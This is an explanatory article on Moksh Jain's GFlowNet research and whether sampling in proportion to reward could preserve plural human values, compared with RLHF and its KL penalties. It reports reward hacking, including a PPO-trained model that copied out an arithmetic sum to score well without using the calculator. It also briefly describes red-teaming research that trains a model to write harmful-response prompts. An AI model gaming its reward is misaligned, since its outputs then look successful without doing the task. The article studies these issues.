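# Moksh Jain, GFlowNets and pluralistic alignment

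## What Moksh Jain has said, and where

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model to maximize its score on a learned measure of what people prefer, which tends to narrow what the model says. They can instead train it to give each answer with probability proportional to its score, so that answers with good but not top scores still appear. Since people's values differ, this should better preserve the range of those values.

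Parts of this argument come from Moksh Jain, a machine learning researcher in Montreal who has co-written papers that describe the narrowing and propose the alternative. Jain's public record on the last step, from varied outputs to people's varied values, consists only of one line on a 2024 conference slide and helping to organize a workshop that year. Jain does not seem to have connected the two ideas in any paper, talk, post or thesis, though there may be more on social media and mailing lists. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction from these parts.

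Jain is a doctoral student at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and at the Université de Montréal, working under Yoshua Bengio. In 2021 Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and three colleagues published the first paper on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, the method behind the alternative. Most of Jain's work since has been on probabilistic inference (roughly, how to draw likely candidates from a huge space of possibilities) and its use in scientific discovery. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), by Yoshua Bengio, Salem Lahlou and colleagues, mentions searches by Jain and co-authors for new antimicrobial peptides, DNA sequences that bind strongly to human transcription factors, and highly fluorescent proteins.

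### The terms of the argument

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on average. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much.

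Any disagreement among the raters has to be reduced to that one score. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh call the result "a single majoritarian compromise".

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few high-reward answers even though many others would also do. A mode is a peak in a distribution, here a cluster of answers that score well. A collapsed model asked for a cat's name twenty times might give the same name eighteen times, though hundreds of names would work. A GFlowNet is a model that learns to build objects step by step, such as a molecule from fragments or a sentence from words, so that each finished object appears in proportion to its reward. An object with twice the reward should appear twice as often.

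Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and perspectives differ. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model might do this. An ordinary question, such as whether parents should pay their children for chores, can illustrate them.

In Overton pluralism, a single response presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The parent who asks would read that payment teaches children about money, that helping at home is part of belonging to a family, and that some families pay only for extra jobs. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

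Steerable pluralism means a user can direct the model to answer faithfully from a chosen perspective. A parent who asks for the view of a tradition that treats housework as a duty would get a no, with that tradition's reasons. Someone has to decide which perspectives to offer, and a perspective defined too broadly can turn into a stereotype.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 55% of parents in some country would say yes, 30% no and 15% that it depends, then out of a thousand separate replies from the model, about 550 should be yes, 300 no and 150 that it depends. Sorensen and colleagues see its main use as simulating or studying a population, such as testing a survey before it goes to real people. It requires a target population, and they note that it is unclear which population that would be for a general chatbot. It might also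 serve an individual parent poorly, since any one reply could be a flat yes with no hint that anyone disagrees.

### From molecules to language models

The word "preferences" appears in Jain's work well before the slide of 2024, but with another meaning. *Multi-Objective GFlowNets* (2022), by Jain, Sharath Chandra Raparthy and colleagues, deals with problems such as drug design, where a candidate has to do well on several conflicting measures at once. A "preference" in that paper is an input that sets how the sampler trades the measures off against each other. During training, the algorithm draws a preference at random, builds a candidate, scores it under that preference and updates the model. After training, a chemist can set the preference and get candidates to suit it. This resembles steerable pluralism, but the chemist is steering a trade-off between chemical properties, not a moral or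 political outlook.

In that work's abstract, which is on Jain's *publications* page, Jain and co-authors also wrote that objectives in practice are often under-specified, and that this makes the diversity of candidates "a key consideration". A computer's score for a molecule is a rough guide to whether the molecule will work, so it is prudent to carry many different candidates forward.

Jain, Tristan Deleu, Jason Hartford and colleagues gave a more technical reason in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023), which compares GFlowNets with methods that learn only from samples the model currently produces. Those methods tend to focus on a single mode, because a model that has found one good region keeps learning from samples in that region. A GFlowNet can also learn from samples from other sources.

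Later in 2023, Hu, Jain and colleagues made the claim about language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, which describes fine-tuning language models as GFlowNets. Edward Hu and Jain, the first two of seven authors, contributed equally. The introduction contains the first premise of the argument. Models trained by reward-maximizing methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, are not trained to capture the full diversity of the target distribution, they wrote, but "settle around a small number of modes". They added that mode collapse does more harm when the target is misspecified, meaning it rewards something other than what its designers wanted.

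In the paper's ethics statement, Hu and colleagues name two areas of safe and explainable AI that their method could help: the interpretability of a model's reasoning, and fine-tuning on human feedback or another external reward. In fine-tuning, they write, varied samples can make "reward hacking" less likely and keep the model from fitting itself too closely to a wrong target. Reward hacking is when a model finds outputs that score well but aren't what anyone wanted. In the paper's arithmetic example, a PPO-trained model earned high rewards for strings of symbols that were not even valid instructions to its calculator. But none of the experiments fine-tuned a model on people's comparisons of answers, so Hu and colleagues suggest this benefit for RLHF without having tested it.

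It is also a suggestion about robustness, which is different from fairness to people with differing values. If a reward model rates long answers too highly, a language model that concentrates on the top-scoring answers will take on that error in full, while one that spreads its answers more widely will be less affected. Sorensen and colleagues object instead that fitting a model to the "average" preference treats informative differences between people as noise. A perfect measure of the average preference would fix the robustness problem but would not answer their objection.

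In scientific uses of GFlowNets, diversity also serves robustness. A chemist who asks for fifty varied molecules expects lab tests to show which ones work, and will drop the rest. No experiment will settle whether parents should pay for chores, and a pluralist would not want the losing answers dropped.

### One line on a slide

The paper earned an honorable mention at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and opened the session *Oral 4D* there on 8 May 2024. In their slides, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) shorten the premise about reward maximization to the statement that reinforcement learning "suffers from mode collapse". A slide near the end, headed "What next?", lists five items, the fourth of which is "Learning from preference data - capturing distribution over preferences!"

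This is the closest that Jain's record comes to the full argument. "Preference data" usually means the comparisons that RLHF learns from, so the slide evidently refers to people's preferences this time and not to chemical trade-offs. The meaning of a distribution over them is less clear. It could be the spread of preferences across different people, which would point towards something like distributional pluralism, or it could be uncertainty about what a single rater, or an average one, prefers. The second reading is at least as natural, because the talk was about Bayesian inference, which represents uncertainty as a distribution over possibilities, and another item on the same slide is about quantifying uncertainty. On that reading, the motive would again be robustness.

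The line also cannot be attributed to Jain alone, because the slides name all seven authors and do not show who gave the talk or who wrote which item. It is fair to call it a research direction that Jain put their name to, but it is too short to count as a position on whose values a model should express.

### The workshops and after

Seven months later, on 14 December 2024, Jain was one of nine organizers of the *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The others were Mikhail Terekhov, Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Mitchell Gordon, Dongyeop Kang, Caglar Gulcehre, Amy Zhang and He He. Gordon also co-wrote the roadmap with Sorensen and colleagues.

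This is good evidence that Jain thought the subject worth a day of the field's attention, but poor evidence of any more specific view. The programme had about forty papers, none of which Jain co-wrote. The speakers presented their own views. The philosopher Seth Lazar, for example, gave a keynote on the philosophical foundations of pluralistic alignment, according to MINT Lab's *NeurIPS Keynote*. The 2024 call for papers is no longer on the workshop's website, and even if it were found, it would be the shared text of nine people, whose own research differs a good deal.

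Jain's other safety work from that year uses diversity for a third purpose. Seanie Lee, Minsu Kim, Jain and colleagues trained one language model to write prompts that provoke harmful responses from another, so that developers could find and fix the weaknesses. They found that existing methods suffered from mode collapse or produced weak attacks, and they used GFlowNet fine-tuning to get a wider range of attack methods.

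The first half of the slide's fourth item, learning from preference data, turned into research. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, a later paper included in Mila's profile of Jain, applies a GFlowNet training objective to several tasks, including tuning a model on preferences. Its abstract reports gains in speed and performance but doesn't mention the second half of the item, the distribution over preferences.

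By May 2026 Jain's homepage listed four research interests: algorithms for probabilistic inference, the use of foundation models for reasoning and decisions under uncertainty, experimental design, and AI systems for scientific discovery. Alignment is not among them. Jain is also not on the committee that ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lists for the second workshop, which took place in Seoul in July. Little can be inferred from that absence, since only four of the original committee's nine members (Wan, Sap, Kang and Zhang) are on the new one. ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* describes current methods as "insufficient for capturing the full spectrum" of people's values, but that is the new organizers' statement and should not be attributed to Jain.

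Other researchers have come closer to stating the connection outright. In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) used GFlowNets to align language models directly with preference data. Their aim was diversity, but they also objected that the standard method overfits the reward, which is again a concern about robustness. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, link the loss of diversity after RLHF to a narrower range of societal perspectives. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a paper about a different training method, lists "pluralistic perspectives" alongside creativity among the things mode collapse puts at risk.

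## Why sampling in proportion to reward could preserve plural views

At its strongest, the argument has four premises, each followed here by its source.

1. Training a model to maximize reward concentrates its answers on the few that score highest, even if others score almost as well. (Jain and co-authors)
2. A model can instead learn to give each answer with probability proportional to its reward. (Jain and co-authors)
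3. A reward learned from people's comparisons can record how many people favor each answer, as well as which answer wins. (Others)
4. On questions where people's values differ, a model should give each view about as often as people hold it. (Others)

If all four are true, a developer who wants a model's answers to reflect the views of a population should train it to sample in proportion to reward. This argument supports distributional pluralism, not the Overton or steerable kinds.

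The claim about maximization goes back to the first GFlowNet paper, *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. In it, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) wrote that reinforcement learning generally maximizes reward by "putting all the probability mass" on the single best sequence of actions. They were writing about molecules, but later evidence on language models is consistent with their claim. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of differing perspectives, reviews studies in which RLHF concentrated a model's answers to survey questions on a few options.

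In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) claim that a reward can record shares of opinion and argue that a model should reproduce them. Sorensen and colleagues argue that standard alignment methods might reduce distributional pluralism. Kwon and colleagues add that answers with little variety may under-represent some demographic groups.

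### How a GFlowNet learns to write

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) until it produces a stop symbol. A language model trained as a GFlowNet writes in the same way, but its training drives the probability of each finished text towards

R(text) / Z

where R(text) is the text's reward, which must be positive, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts.

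Bengio and colleagues derive this from a network of flows, like water in branching pipes. An amount Z enters at the empty text and divides among the possible next tokens at each step, and an amount R(text) leaves wherever a text ends. Suppose only three texts have more than a negligible reward: "Yes" with 2, "Yes, sometimes" with 1, and "No" with 1. Z is then 4. Three units flow to "Yes", where two leave and one continues to "sometimes". A model that follows each branch in proportion to its flow begins with "Yes" three-quarters of the time and stops there two-thirds of the time. It therefore gives the plain "Yes" half the time, which is its reward of 2 divided by 4.

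Molecules are harder to sample in proportion to reward because the same molecule can be built in many different orders. Bengio and colleagues prove that a method that ignores this makes a molecule with ten possible orders ten times too likely. They designed GFlowNets to correct for it. Text generated left to right doesn't need the correction, because each string can be built in only one order.

Real text has far too many possible continuations for anyone to add up the flows. Hu and colleagues instead used a version of the subtrajectory balance loss, which comes from *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022), another paper that Jain co-wrote. (A loss is a measure of error that training reduces.) Write tᵢ for the first i tokens of a text that is n tokens long. The loss for that text is the sum, over every pair of points with 0 ≤ i < j ≤ n, of

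( log ( R(tᵢ) · q(tᵢ → tⱼ) · q(stop | tⱼ) / ( R(tⱼ) · q(stop | tᵢ) ) ) )²

R(tᵢ) and R(tⱼ) are the rewards for ending the text at the earlier and later points. The term q(tᵢ → tⱼ) is the model's probability of adding exactly the tokens that lead from the shorter text to the longer one. The two "stop" terms are its probabilities of ending the text at each point. The q terms give the model's odds of writing the longer text rather than the shorter one, and the fraction divides those odds by the ratio of the two rewards. If the odds equal the reward ratio, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the pair adds nothing to the loss.

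In the earlier example, "Yes" has a reward of 2 and "Yes, sometimes" has a reward of 1. If the model stops after "Yes" half the time and adds "sometimes" the other half, always stopping after that, the fraction is (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (1 × 0.5), which is 2. The error is the square of the fraction's logarithm. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the error is about 0.48. Training reduces the error by making the model stop more often after "Yes", and the error reaches zero when the model stops there two-thirds of the time.

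If the loss is zero for every text, each text is in the right proportion to all of its beginnings. Any two texts share at least the empty beginning, so they are also in the right proportion to each other. Since probabilities add up to 1, each text must have probability R(text)/Z. Training doesn't require calculating Z, because it cancels out of every comparison.

This is also why a GFlowNet can learn from texts that the current model did not write. Ordinary reward maximization raises the average reward of the model's own outputs, so it needs fresh outputs to estimate that average. In subtrajectory balance, the correct odds between two texts depend only on their rewards, regardless of who wrote them. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with their original loss, training on samples from another source leads to the same solution, provided that those samples cover all the possibilities and the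 model is flexible enough to fit the target.

Hu and colleagues drew their training texts from the current model, a version of it with altered randomness, and a store of earlier texts. This is useful for pluralism because a developer could put a minority answer into the training data even if the model had almost stopped producing it.

Training a real model never reduces the loss to exactly zero. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the remaining loss to the gap between a model's outputs and the target, and gives conditions under which training converges.

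### From comparisons to shares

Suppose 60% of a population prefer answer A to a question and 40% prefer answer B. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

exp(score of A) / ( exp(score of A) + exp(score of B) )

For this to equal 0.6, A's score must be higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Only the difference matters, so B's score can be 0 and A's 0.405.

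A pure maximizer always outputs A. If it outputs A with probability p, its average score is 0.405p, which is highest when p is 1. It would do so with a majority of any size. Xiao and colleagues use a split of 51% to 49%, where the scores are nearly equal but the maximizer still never outputs the minority's answer.

A model that samples in proportion to exp(score) gives A a weight of 1.5 and B a weight of 1. It therefore outputs A 60% of the time and B 40%, preserving the information about the minority that the scores contain and maximization discards.

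This result holds only if the GFlowNet's reward is exp(score), not the score itself, and is used without sharpening. GFlowNet researchers often sharpen the reward by raising it to a power, so that the model favors the best candidates more strongly. Squaring it here would give A about 69% of the answers. In their arithmetic experiment, Hu and colleagues ended training with a reward temperature of 0.5, which amounts to squaring the reward. Sharpening is sensible for finding good solutions, but it would distort a population's views.

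The example also gives each view only one wording. If A had one wording and B had three, each with the same score as before, B would have a total weight of 3 against A's 1.5, and the model would express B two-thirds of the time even though most people prefer A. To get a 60/40 split in ordinary prose, a developer would need a way to count views rather than wordings.

Even if the arithmetic is right, the idea that 40% of people should get 40% of the answers needs a defense. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no method can both guarantee proportional representation, as the paper defines it, and always choose an answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example, majority rule requires A every time, so a developer who prefers majority rule has no reason to see the maximizer's behavior as a fault.

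### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose the same target, which they call "preference matching". A model's probability for each response should be exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all responses. They want this only for prompts about opinion or preference, which have no single correct answer. A model should not give a wrong date for a battle 10% of the time just because 10% of people believe it.

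Xiao and colleagues do this with PPO rather than a GFlowNet, adding a bonus for variety to the score. The bonus is the negative logarithm of the model's own probability for the response. Its average is the entropy of the model's answers, a standard measure of how spread out they are. In the 60/40 example, always saying A gives a total of 0.405, splitting the answers evenly gives about 0.896, and splitting them 60/40 gives the maximum, about 0.916. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the model can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, this is the only bonus that works, apart from terms that don't affect the result.

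Standard RLHF has a KL penalty in place of this bonus, so its target also depends on how likely the reference model was to produce each response. Xiao and colleagues show that the resulting bias would remain even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. This strengthens the case against standard RLHF, because better preference data alone would not remove the bias.

In practice, the direct version of preference matching produced unreadable text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and it is usually low for natural text. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suspect this happened because there are so many possible responses. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, but the reward model gives each of them some weight, and together they can outweigh the sensible answers.

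To solve this, they applied the variety bonus only to responses to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability. They tested this version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset of people's comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and measured how far the language model's relative probabilities for them diverged from the reward model's. The divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

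The gains were moderate, and a large gap remained. The Llama responses also grew from 108 tokens to 254 on average, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. By that measure, the model that matched preferences better gave less varied responses. The test also compares the language model only with the reward model, so it doesn't measure whether either one reflects what people think.

### The experiments of 2023

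Hu and colleagues compared GFlowNet fine-tuning with PPO on two tasks. Both tasks used a version of GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021 that is small by current standards.

In one task, the model was prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100. Every number should have been equally likely, but the original model strongly favored some. Its divergence from the uniform target was 3.37, where 0 is a perfect match and a model that always gave the same number would score about 4.6. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0000975. After PPO, most outputs were valid numbers, but the distribution was still highly skewed.

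PPO makes outputs more likely if they earn more than average and less likely if they earn less. Here, every valid integer earned the same reward, so on average there was no gradient. A model that always says 7 earns as much as one that spreads its answers evenly. PPO therefore failed to correct an existing skew, which is weaker evidence than if it had caused one.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary supervised training would also have solved this task, since anyone can generate uniform random numbers to train on. It would also work for an opinion question if a pollster has already counted the answers. A GFlowNet is useful when a developer can score answers but has no examples in the right proportions.

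The underlying weakness has persisted in newer models. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work from the same year that found instruction-tuned models settled on one answer when asked for a random draw, even though they could describe the target distribution correctly. It also argues that restoring diversity is not the same as matching a specific distribution. In the 60/40 example, a model that answered A half the time would be more varied than the population it was supposed to reflect.

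The other task was addition and subtraction with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. To solve 9 + 4 − 8, the model had to write "9 + 4 =", receive 13, then write "13 − 8 =". Hu and colleagues trained it on 1,000 problems with three or four numbers and added 50 worked demonstrations to the GFlowNet's store of texts. They then tested it on new problems, including some with five numbers.

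| Method | Three operands | Four operands | Five operands (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO failed here through reward hacking. The reward was the probability that the original language model gave to the written steps and the correct answer together, and language models tend to give high probability to repetition. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO-trained model copied out the sum without using the calculator. That output had a log reward of −2.39, while the correct steps had −11.72.

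Hu and colleagues say the GFlowNet succeeded because it matched the whole distribution, which kept it from collapsing onto one bad mode. This can't be the full explanation. The copied sum's log reward was 9.33 higher than that of the correct steps, which makes its reward about 11,000 times as large, so a model that sampled in exact proportion to reward would almost never write the correct steps. The trained GFlowNet must have been far from its target distribution, at least on that problem, and got better answers as a result.

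The 50 demonstrations probably account for much of the GFlowNet's accuracy. Without them, it fell to 22.6% on three operands and 3.4% on five, both below PPO's results. Standard PPO has no store of texts to put demonstrations in, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in what the methods learned from. The result shows the value of being able to learn from texts the model didn't write, but it is poor evidence that proportional sampling protects against a bad reward.

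In a third experiment, closer to ordinary writing, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, another small model, to continue passages from the web with likely sentences. At lower temperatures, the trained model's best sentences were more probable than those from diverse beam search, the leading alternative, and its samples were more varied. But the alternatives all drew text from the original model, so the experiment doesn't compare the GFlowNet with reward maximization.

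Neither of the comparisons with PPO involved human values or preference data. For the random integers, the researchers themselves chose how often each number should appear. Each arithmetic problem had one correct answer, so variety was useful only for finding a way to reach it. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists later uses of GFlowNets with language models, mostly in reasoning and red-teaming. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers try to match a model's outputs to a distribution of human values, whatever the training method.

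## Whether it differs from RLHF in theory and in tests

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, so it differs from the pure reward maximization contrasted with proportional sampling so far. With the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability set by a formula, and a GFlowNet with a suitable reward arrives at the same distribution. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) accepted that reward maximization alone leads to "distribution collapse", but saw the penalized version as fitting a distribution.

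### The target of RLHF

Write p(y) for the trained model's probability of answer y, and ref(y) for the reference model's. The KL divergence between them is the average of log( p(y) / ref(y) ) over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. RLHF maximizes the average, over the trained model's own answers, of

score(y) − β · log( p(y) / ref(y) )

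Now define a target distribution

target(y) = ref(y) · exp( score(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives score(y) = β · log( target(y) / ref(y) ) + β · log Z. If we put this in place of the score, ref(y) cancels and the quantity to maximize becomes

β · log Z − β · (KL divergence between the trained model and the target)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions match, so the optimum is the target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this derivation, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has the same result.

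In the 60/40 example, exp(score) is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The formula raises these values to the power 1/β and multiplies the results by the reference model's probabilities.

| Reference model's split (A/B) | RLHF optimum at β = 1 | RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 60/40 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| 90/10 | 93/7 | 99.8/0.2 |
| 10/90 | 14/86 | 86/14 |

With β = 1, only an even reference model gives the population's shares. A reference model that already had the right shares would lose them, because people's preference for A would count twice. A developer can't fix this by tuning β. With the 10/90 reference model, a β of about 0.16 gives 60/40, but with the 90/10 model no positive β does, because the model already favors A too much and the scores push it further. A training run also normally uses one β for all questions, while the reference model's split differs from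 question to question.

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and the reference model gives both equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that under common settings, a collapsed model is the correct solution to the problem developers have posed, and that better data, more computing power or perfect optimization would not change this. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used.

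*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. This is true if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, but in the example of Slocum and colleagues, the 20% minority's answer would still appear only about once in a million replies.

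### The same target for a GFlowNet

If a GFlowNet's reward is ref(y) · exp(score(y)/β), its target is the RLHF optimum by definition. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), which Jain co-authored, uses this reward. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer equal probability, its target would give answer A a probability of 98%, the same as RLHF's.

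The overlap extends to how the models learn. Hu and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that, for generating text, their loss is equivalent to "path consistency", an objective from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. That branch of the field maximizes reward plus the entropy of the model's choices. Suppose the reward in such a method is the logarithm of the GFlowNet reward above, and entropy has a weight of 1. The total is then the average of

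log ref(y) + score(y)/β − log p(y)

which is the RLHF objective divided by β. Both have the same optimum.

Earlier work had established the equivalence only for objects that can be built in a single order, such as text. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) proved that it also holds for objects that can be built in several orders, such as molecules, provided that rewards added at the intermediate steps offset the number of possible orders. The weight on entropy still has to be 1.

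They also point out that the first GFlowNet paper compared its method with PPO using a weight below 1 and no intermediate rewards, so PPO converged to a distribution different from the GFlowNet's target distribution. With the right settings, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm did about as well as GFlowNet methods on several tasks, and in a test on small molecules it found more distinct high-reward candidates than any of them.

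GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two answers have equal rewards, the RLHF optimum keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. So in the random-number experiment of 2023, a model that started out favoring some integers would go on favoring them. Hu and colleagues' GFlowNet removed the skew because its target was uniform and did not include the reference model's probabilities. If they had multiplied the reward by those probabilities, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would have kept the skew too.

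Some researchers blame collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. The version used in RLHF averages over the trained model's answers and is reputed to settle on only one peak of a target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too inflexible to fit the whole target. A flexible model can fit it with either version, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

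Their own remedy changes the reward rather than the algorithm. It raises the reward of every answer above a quality threshold by just enough to make all those answers equally likely at the optimum. This produces variety, but the model would not match a population split 60/40 between answers A and B. It would give the two answers equally often if both passed the threshold, and would nearly always give A if only A did.

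### Where training misses its target

All of this describes a perfectly trained model, and a real one may behave differently. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of training on problems with checkable answers. Every correct solution earns the same reward, yet if one starts out even slightly more likely than the others, training drives its share of the correct answers towards 100%. The analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which would have to counteract this tendency in RLHF, so it doesn't show that RLHF itself ends this way.

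*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) concerns GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same question against one another. According to the paper, GRPO's KL penalty stops the model from drifting but does not stop it from collapsing onto one of the high-reward answers. If those answers have equal rewards, the exact optimum would keep them in the reference model's proportions, so the collapse would have to come from the training.

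*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, so that rare outcomes count for more. The model then produces outcomes in proportion to their reward, without a GFlowNet loss.

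The penalty itself can also contain errors. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which Jain co-wrote, examines how developers code the KL penalty. Training programs estimate the divergence from samples because there are too many possible texts to calculate it exactly. The two common estimates are both right on average. But training uses the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model, and an estimate that is right on average can still give the wrong gradient.

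The simplest estimate of the penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities. Subtracting it from the reward gives a gradient that is correct on average. If a developer instead adds it to the loss and differentiates it, the average gradient is zero, because raising the probability of some texts lowers that of others and these changes cancel out over the model's own samples. The penalty then does nothing, on average, to hold the model near the reference. A second estimate, which varies less from sample to sample, gives a biased gradient whether it is subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. GRPO popularized adding it to the loss, which Shah and colleagues say does not optimize the intended objective.

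They trained two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The correct version was stable and gave the best results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. The simple estimate in the loss made training unstable, and the second estimate in the reward made training break down. GRPO's version was stable despite its bias.

These findings weaken the claim that RLHF in practice reaches the distribution its formula gives, but less than they might seem to. PPO-based RLHF traditionally puts the penalty in the reward, where the simple estimate is correct. The tests all used reasoning tasks and measured accuracy and stability, not how closely a model matched the target distribution.

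Tiapkin and colleagues also show that when a GFlowNet learns only from its own fresh samples, its average gradient under trajectory balance, a common GFlowNet loss, matches that of ordinary entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, apart from a constant factor. Any difference between the resulting models would have to come mainly from the GFlowNet's ability to learn from other texts as well.

### One penalty with two functions

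A KL penalty combines an entropy term, which rewards varied answers, with a cross-entropy term, which keeps the text fluent by penalizing answers that are improbable under the reference model. In standard RLHF, the coefficient β sets the strength of both terms, so a developer who lowers it to let the model learn more from people's preferences also lowers the reward for variety.

Slocum and colleagues separate them in a method called Soft Preference Learning. They use α for the weight on entropy and keep β for the weight on cross-entropy. If a share s of people prefer an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to

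ref(y)^(β/α) · s^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the 90/10 reference model in the example gives a split of about 65/35, while standard RLHF at the same β gives 99.8/0.2. The 10/90 model gives about 55/45. Both splits are close to 60/40, and the reference model still has some influence over which texts are plausible. With β at zero, the split would be exactly 60/40. This case is the preference matching of Xiao and colleagues, whose direct version produced unreadable text.

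The experiments used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as RLHF. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, on a public set of comparisons of chat responses. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. On all nine plots, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied text from a trained model. On six of the nine, it also beat every other sampling technique they tried.

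Standard DPO did best on easy and medium math problems, but on the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method solved 10% more than standard DPO. The new method also made models less overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with similar accuracy.

However, quality began to fall as α approached the proportional setting, and the best results came from values between that setting and standard RLHF. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the ratings is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the chat dataset, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, proportional sampling would reproduce mistakes that favoring the majority corrects.

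The case against the standard KL penalty is good, but it does not specifically support GFlowNets, because a developer can also get nearly proportional answers by changing two weights in an existing method.

### Tests on preference data

Kwon and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on two public datasets of human comparisons, one of chat responses and one of summaries. Their GFlowNet method, GDPO, competed with PPO, DPO and several others. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against reference answers, which gave the win rate. For diversity, they converted responses into numerical vectors that represent meaning and measured the average distance between pairs. On the chat data, the results for DPO and GDPO were:

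| Method | Sampling temperature | Win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8% (±1.91) | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7% (±1.78) | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6% (±13.2) | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7% (±9.03) | 69.0 |

GDPO's responses were about twice as diverse as DPO's at the same temperature, and raising DPO's temperature ruined its answers before they became as diverse as GDPO's. It is hard to judge how much quality GDPO loses. Its average win rate was eight points lower, but the margin of error is so wide that the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. GDPO did worse than the other methods on summaries, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to consistency mattering more than variety in that task.

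The experiment changed both the algorithm and the target. GDPO's reward combines the reference model's probabilities, an extra term for where a response should stop, and a preference term that treats the winner of each comparison as certainly better. The resulting target differs from the RLHF optimum, so the gain in diversity could come from the new reward, the GFlowNet loss or both. It also differs from the proportional target in the original argument, because a response that won narrowly counts the same as one that everybody preferred.

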